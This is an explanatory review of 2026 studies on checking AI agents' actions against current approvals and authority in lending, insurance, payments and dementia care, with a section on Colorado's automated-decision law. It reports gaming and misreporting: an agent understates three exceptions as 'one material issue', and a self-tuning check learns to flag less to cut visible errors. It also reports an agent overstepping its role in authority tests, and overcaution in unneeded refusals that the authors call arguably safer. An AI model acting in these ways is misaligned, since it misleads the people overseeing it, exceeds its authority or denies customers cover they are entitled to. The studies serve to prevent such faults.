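| Credit | Deciding before the required sources have answered | Get the missing evidence, then decide | Escalate the case undecided | Simulation with no language model |
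| Insurance | Committing to cover on an approval that lacks authority or is out of date | Get a senior underwriter to approve the current facts | Withhold the cover until that review | Design with 42 scripted cases, and a separate offline test of a language model on 500 cases |
| Banking | Releasing a payment after the authority for it has ended | Get new evidence or a new approval, then check again | Hold the payment, with an owner and deadlines | Simulation with no language model |
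| Dementia care | Contacting someone without consent, or changing treatment | Use a permitted reminder or another approved route | Leave the action undone and the task open | Design with 18 scripted cases and mock tools |

### Credit: deciding without the evidence

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, reports a simulation called CACE-Bench, in which a lender's software checks 23,000 cases from seven Latin American jurisdictions for compliance. Each case needs several kinds of evidence, and evidence providers sometimes fail to respond. If any source needed for the compliance conclusion has not responded, the correct result is to escalate.

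This happened in 3,582 cases, or 15.6% of the total. A pipeline that ignored whether its sources had responded still made a decision in 55.1% of them. Akhtyamov calls these silent decisions because the output looks like any other decision. Adding a "judge-and-recovery" layer cut the share to 6.5%.

This improvement was calculated from a model of the layer, not measured in working software. The model assumes that the layer detects each error with probability 0.85 and corrects each detected error with probability 0.92, so it removes 0.85 × 0.92 = 78.2% of errors and leaves 21.8%. Multiplying the original error rates by 21.8% reproduces most of the results.

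| Error | Without the layer | With the layer | Predicted from the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent decision | 55.1% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| False compliance flag | 22.5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Missed compliance flag | 15.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Hallucination | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Silent decisions fell further than the two rates predict, so something else in the simulation must have contributed. The 55.1% also comes from a simulated pipeline, and real lenders may do better or worse. The simulation is more useful for defining and counting the fault. A lender could count its own silent decisions by checking whether every required source had responded before each past decision was made.

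### Credit: when the rule itself changes

Akhtyamov's main experiment concerns a different problem, in which a regulator reinterprets a rule and the lender's old check starts to reject cases that now comply. The simulated check flags a case if a name matches certain records, such as adverse news reports, and the person's ownership stake is at least 25%. In one version of the change, the relevant stake becomes the product of the stakes along a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 24%. The new rule clears this case, but the old check might still flag it because of the 40% stake.

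Software then searches for a better check, and an admission gate tests each proposed change on past cases relabelled under the new rule. Suppose the change is meant to reduce false flags. Let n be the number of cases that should be clear, b the number of false flags the change removes and c the number it adds. The net gain is

(b − c) ÷ n,

and it must be above zero even at the low end of its 95% confidence interval. The change may also turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong.

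One proposal was to stop treating formal designations, such as sanctions listings, as reasons to flag anyone. It removed 287 false flags and added 4 among 4,561 cases, a net gain of 6.2%, so it passed the first test. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong (12.9%), so the gate rejected it.

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of them increased errors on past cases set aside for checking. Those cases came from the same pool as the gate's own test cases, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with no gate, where the software kept any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work, is more informative. Of the 550 changes it kept, 309 were harmful, and in 49 runs the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

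This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they saw the false flags and almost none of the misses. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag less. Marín and Chaudhary warned about this danger in automatic loosening, and here it arose without an attacker. A lender that judges its agent by customer complaints could have the same problem, since applicants complain about wrong refusals but seldom about loans they should not have received.

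The software also could not work out the new rule itself, so a person had to write it first. When the gate used the old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the exactly correct check. Even with the new rule, the 0.5% tolerance was sometimes too strict. For the largest change to the ownership rule, the gate blocked the correct check in five of ten runs, and doubling the tolerance fixed this without admitting a harmful change. A random search drew all the proposals from a set that included the correct answer, so the experiment tests the gate and not a language model's ability to find good changes.

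### Insurance: submission 8871

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) follows an invented application for commercial property insurance, submission 8871, with $8.2 million of insured value. The insurer's rules require a senior underwriter to approve an exposure of that size. They also require a separate record of every material exception to the underwriting guidelines. The agent's goal is to bind the policy, which commits the insurer to the cover. The design treats binding as irreversible.

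1. A document parser finds three exceptions, and the system records them as facts.
2. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends binding. The system stores this as the agent's assertion, so it does not replace the three facts, and the contradiction can trigger an escalation.
3. A junior underwriter approves the policy after reading the summary. The junior has access to the binding tool but no authority over an exposure of this size, so the system sends the case to a senior colleague.
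4. The senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions, resolves the faulty summary and approves. The system issues an allowance, which is permission to carry out the action while the relevant facts stay the same.
5. An inspection company reports a fourth exception, and the system cancels the allowance.
6. The agent tries to bind the policy. The system checks the case again and withholds the action.

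The junior's approval is a recoverable violation because someone else in the company has the missing authority. The stop in step 6 is also temporary. The record of the senior underwriter's approval is still accurate, but it covers three exceptions, and nobody has approved a policy with four. If the policy belonged to a class of insurance that the company had not filed with its regulator, nobody there could approve it, so the system should deny the request rather than escalate it.

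The system saves every input to a decision, including facts, thresholds and rule versions, so it can detect when a permission is out of date. A later change to any of these inputs permanently cancels the permission. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may approve a $4,800 claim alone because it is below $5,000. Before payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim needs senior approval. If another estimate brought it back to $4,800, the old permission would still be void and the system would have to decide again.

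An event that changes none of the saved inputs leaves the allowance in place. In five test cases with many irrelevant events, a simpler version that reacted to every change repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version with saved inputs did neither, but it relies on someone listing the relevant inputs correctly. If the list for 8871 had left out inspection reports, the old approval would have stayed in force after step 5.

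Bhadane and colleagues also tested the design on 42 hand-written cases. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after someone gave it. The system held the action in 14 of those cases. In the other case, the action was valid when the system sent it but became wrong before it took effect, and the system compensated for it afterwards.

| | Check once, at approval | Check again after relevant changes |
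|---|---|---|
| Actions with harmful effects, of 23 that should not have run | 15 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers built the comparison system so that it could not check again, which made the result in the first row almost certain. A gate that tests current facts just before each action would catch many of the same problems. The saved inputs add a record of which approval the agent is relying on, who gave it and what that person knew. The drawback, shown in the second row, is that reviewers receive nearly three times as many cases.

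### Insurance: a critic before the human decision

Scripted cases cannot show how often a real model writes a summary like "one material issue". *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 curated underwriting cases. One copy of the model drafts a recommendation to bind, decline or refer the case. A second copy, acting as a sceptical reviewer, checks the draft against the documents and guidelines. The first copy then revises its draft once, and a human underwriter makes the decision. The agent's output form has no field that could bind a policy.

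| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases recommended for binding by mistake | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

Recovery here usually means adding a condition. In one case, the agent recommended cover at a reduced premium for a 1970 apartment building, ignoring that it still had its original wiring. After the critic cited the relevant guideline, the agent made the offer conditional on an electrical update within a year, which matched the human underwriter's decision. In another case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but its menu listed a full bar. The revised recommendation made cover conditional on resolving the contradiction.

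The critic also made the agent stop more often. In 20 cases from unfamiliar types of insurance, the agent deferred to a person every time with the critic and four times without it. In 25 tests of its authority, it suggested actions beyond its role seven times without the critic and never with it.

Roy and Singh also found that the agent with the critic was too cautious in about 3% of cases, recommending unnecessary refusals or conditions. They call this arguably the safer kind of mistake, though it might not be for a business that needs cover to open. The 3% is a rough figure because the reported errors don't add up to the total implied by the agent's accuracy. Accuracy of 96% implies 20 wrong recommendations, but they report about five cases wrongly bound and about five false negatives. Wrong referrals may account for some of the rest.

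The critic, another language model, missed 13% of genuine problems, and about one in eight of its warnings was a false alarm. The agent cannot bind a policy because its output form is restricted and a human makes the decision. Roy and Singh treat their figures as upper bounds for real use, since real submissions are messier than curated ones. They did not test whether underwriters would notice the remaining mistakes.

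### Banking: what exactly did the approver approve?

In *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026) study a payment that is acceptable when the agent assesses it but may no longer be when the bank commits to it. In their main example, earlier payments have used 20 units of a 100-unit cap, so a 60-unit payment fits. But the agent may release only up to 50 units alone, so the payment needs a person's approval.

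The bank records the approval as a token that is valid for one request, amount, mandate (the authority that the bank has delegated), policy version, system configuration and decision version. The token also expires. If the agent changes the amount to 65 units, or new evidence changes the decision, the token is no longer valid and someone has to approve again.

In one worked example of recovery, a material question about the payment is open at the start, so the agent asks for clarification. A favourable answer arrives at time 6. Any earlier approval would now be out of date, so a person approves the payment at time 7. At time 10 the bank checks all the conditions again and commits the payment.

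Now suppose the bank withdraws the agent's mandate at time 9. The bank must then hold the payment at time 10, even though the assessment was correct and the payment still fits the cap. If the bank withdraws the mandate at time 11 instead, the commitment is valid because the authority existed when the bank made it. The bank therefore has to record the order of events reliably.

Two 40-unit payments can each fit under a 70-unit cap but exceed it together, so the bank checks the cap, reserves the money and writes the record in a single step.

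The same step tests whether the bank could cover its losses if payments went wrong. Kurz and colleagues call this recovery capacity, which is unrelated to finding a compliant action. Suppose an existing payment could lose 4 units and the new one 6. If the bank has a restricted fund of 4 that can cover only the existing payment and a general fund of 6 that can cover either, both losses are covered. If the restricted fund held 6 and the general fund 4, the total would still be 10, but 2 units of the new payment's possible loss would be uncovered. In a test of 576 configurations, a check that only added up the funds accepted 69 in which some losses were uncovered.

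In the main test, the payment should have been blocked in 123 of the 144 constructed histories. A version that reused the earlier state released 23 of those 123 payments. The versions that checked the current state released none of them and blocked no valid payment. The test involved no language model. It ended when the bank recorded its commitment, so it does not show whether the money would have arrived.

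Kurz and colleagues found another fault that no check at the moment of payment can detect. A bank might authorise a rule that puts the customer's waiting time first, while the software receives a version that puts the bank's own effort first. In the simulation, this reversal changed the chosen way of handling the request in 96 of 576 contexts (or 4 of the 32 that really differed), and the software followed its instructions correctly every time. A log with only the amount, time and result would look the same either way. To find the fault, a reviewer needs both the rule the bank authorised and the rule the software applied.

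Holding a payment still affects the customer, who may have rent to pay. Any sound stop needs an owner and a deadline. The design also gives each hold a replacement owner, a permitted next action, a deadline for updating the customer and an escalation that accounts for payment cut-off times. When a deadline passes, the case moves to someone else, but the payment does not go out automatically. Kurz and colleagues based these requirements partly on a survey with 15 responses and did not test them. The median rating for usefulness was 90 out of 100, but the rating for how easy staff would find the process was 72.

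### Care: what happens to the task after a block

In dementia care, an agent can respect every prohibition and still leave a patient in danger. In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) describe a design for people who live at home with connected devices, and work through a case in which a medication dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. The person may have missed the dose, but they may also have taken it elsewhere, the message may be late, or the device may be faulty.

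The contract sorts the agent's possible actions into five classes:

| Class | Agent's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Record an event | Note a routine movement in the home |
| A1 | Suggest or explain | Suggest a review of changed sleep |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that someone authorised in advance | Send a reminder that the person has agreed to |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary with a professional |
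| A4 | None | Diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny a service |

The agent has no tool for anything in A4, so it cannot change a dose however persuasive its reasoning. For the other classes, the gate works out the compliant set:

F = {a : C(a) × R(a) × P(a) × Q(a) = 1, and ρ is in the range set for a}.

C, R, P and Q each equal 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails. C covers consent and purpose, R the roles of the people involved, P the action class and any approval, and Q data quality. The number ρ is a risk score for the workflow. A single failed check makes the product zero and excludes the action. The planner then ranks the remaining actions by benefit minus likely harm, workload and uncertainty.

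If no action satisfies the contract, the system refuses the tool call, asks for clarification or transfers the case to a person by a route fixed in advance. The medication dispenser's agent can usually do something useful within its contract, such as sending the agreed reminder, requesting confirmation or, if it detects a possible fault, asking for a service review.

Suppose the agent's next step is to message the patient's daughter, but the patient has withdrawn consent for that contact. The gate should block the message. But if the system then stopped silently, nobody, including the daughter, would know about the gap, and the patient might go without the medicine even though every part of the software had followed its rules. In Medda and Gong's design, the block triggers an approved service route, and the task stays open with an owner and a deadline.

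Under the rules for closing a task, delivering a message does not show that anyone has accepted the task, and accepting it does not show that anyone has resolved the concern. A nurse who hands a case to a pharmacist remains responsible until the pharmacist accepts it. If the patient has no family carer, the task goes to a professional service. Suspected emergencies follow a route that clinicians have approved in advance, and the language model cannot downgrade them.

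Medda and Gong cite an American study that shows why unowned tasks matter. Of 88 people with dementia whose care was split among several providers, 18% reported that nobody had followed up test results properly, and 18% reported harm or another adverse event that they blamed on poor coordination.

The design gave the required result in all 18 scripted cases, while a simple event-triggered system did so in two and a planner with no memory in one. The system made five forbidden calls when only its policy gate was removed. Removing only the memory of open tasks led to no forbidden calls, but the system lost all six tasks that should have stayed open.

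Medda and Gong wrote the cases to match their own requirements and used mock tools and no patient data, so the results show only that the design does what they intended. Better coordination may not improve health. A review they cite found strong evidence that case management does not reduce hospital admissions for people with dementia. The closest thing to a deployment they mention is a pilot at the Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, where an agent helps staff check potential corporate partners and does not deal with patients.

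### What the law adds when the answer is no

An organisation's own rules are not the only source of duties after a refusal. Colorado has passed one of the more specific laws on the subject. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about an individual's access to lending, insurance, health care, employment and some other services. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that uses such technology must:

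- tell people clearly that it is doing so
- describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone
- correct factual errors in personal data on request
- offer meaningful human review and reconsideration after such a decision, if the person asks
- keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 20 November 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date. Enforcement may start later. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026) reports that a federal court has barred Colorado's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. The detailed rules were also unfinished in October, when the state published an interim draft.

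The law would apply differently in the four fields. It clearly covers the refusal of a personal loan if the agent materially influenced the decision. It probably doesn't cover submission 8871, because it protects individuals and the application is for commercial property. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists fraud prevention among the exclusions, so a payment that a bank holds because of unusual activity may be excluded. Organisations under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, are generally exempt, so many care providers would be too.

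An organisation may still be covered by the law even if a person signs off each decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), written for employers, explains that the draft rules presume a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its recommendation and the decision matches it. This presumption would often apply to an insurer that used a system like Roy and Singh's for household policies. According to Jones Walker, the person who reviews a contested refusal must also have the authority to override it and must not defer to the system's output.

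The draft also affects what a system should record when it stops. If information was incomplete, the refusal notice would have to state what was missing. Where possible, the organisation would also have to pause the adverse outcome while it corrects the data. A lender whose software stores a failed credit lookup as "declined" could not state what was missing.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. According to Akhtyamov, the duties for these systems, including human oversight under Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027. He proposes to meet Article 14 by having compliance staff write the rules and by escalating cases to people, but his simulation tested neither, and no regulator has reviewed his proposal. He also notes that American guidance on model risk, which bank regulators revised in April 2026, does not cover agentic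 AI.

Lenders also have older duties under American credit law, which has rules on notices of adverse action and on counteroffers, and under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions made solely by automated means. A refusal, a $24,000 counteroffer and an application still waiting for a credit file may each need a different response under these rules, so the lender's lawyers should supply the notice and deadline for each.

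An organisation that buys its agent from a supplier can put some of the same limits into a legal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests listing the actions the agent may take without approval, those that need a person's approval and those it must never take. It also advises customers to confirm that an unauthorised action would breach the agreement. A payment above the agent's limit could then put the supplier in breach, as well as being a fault in the customer's own process.
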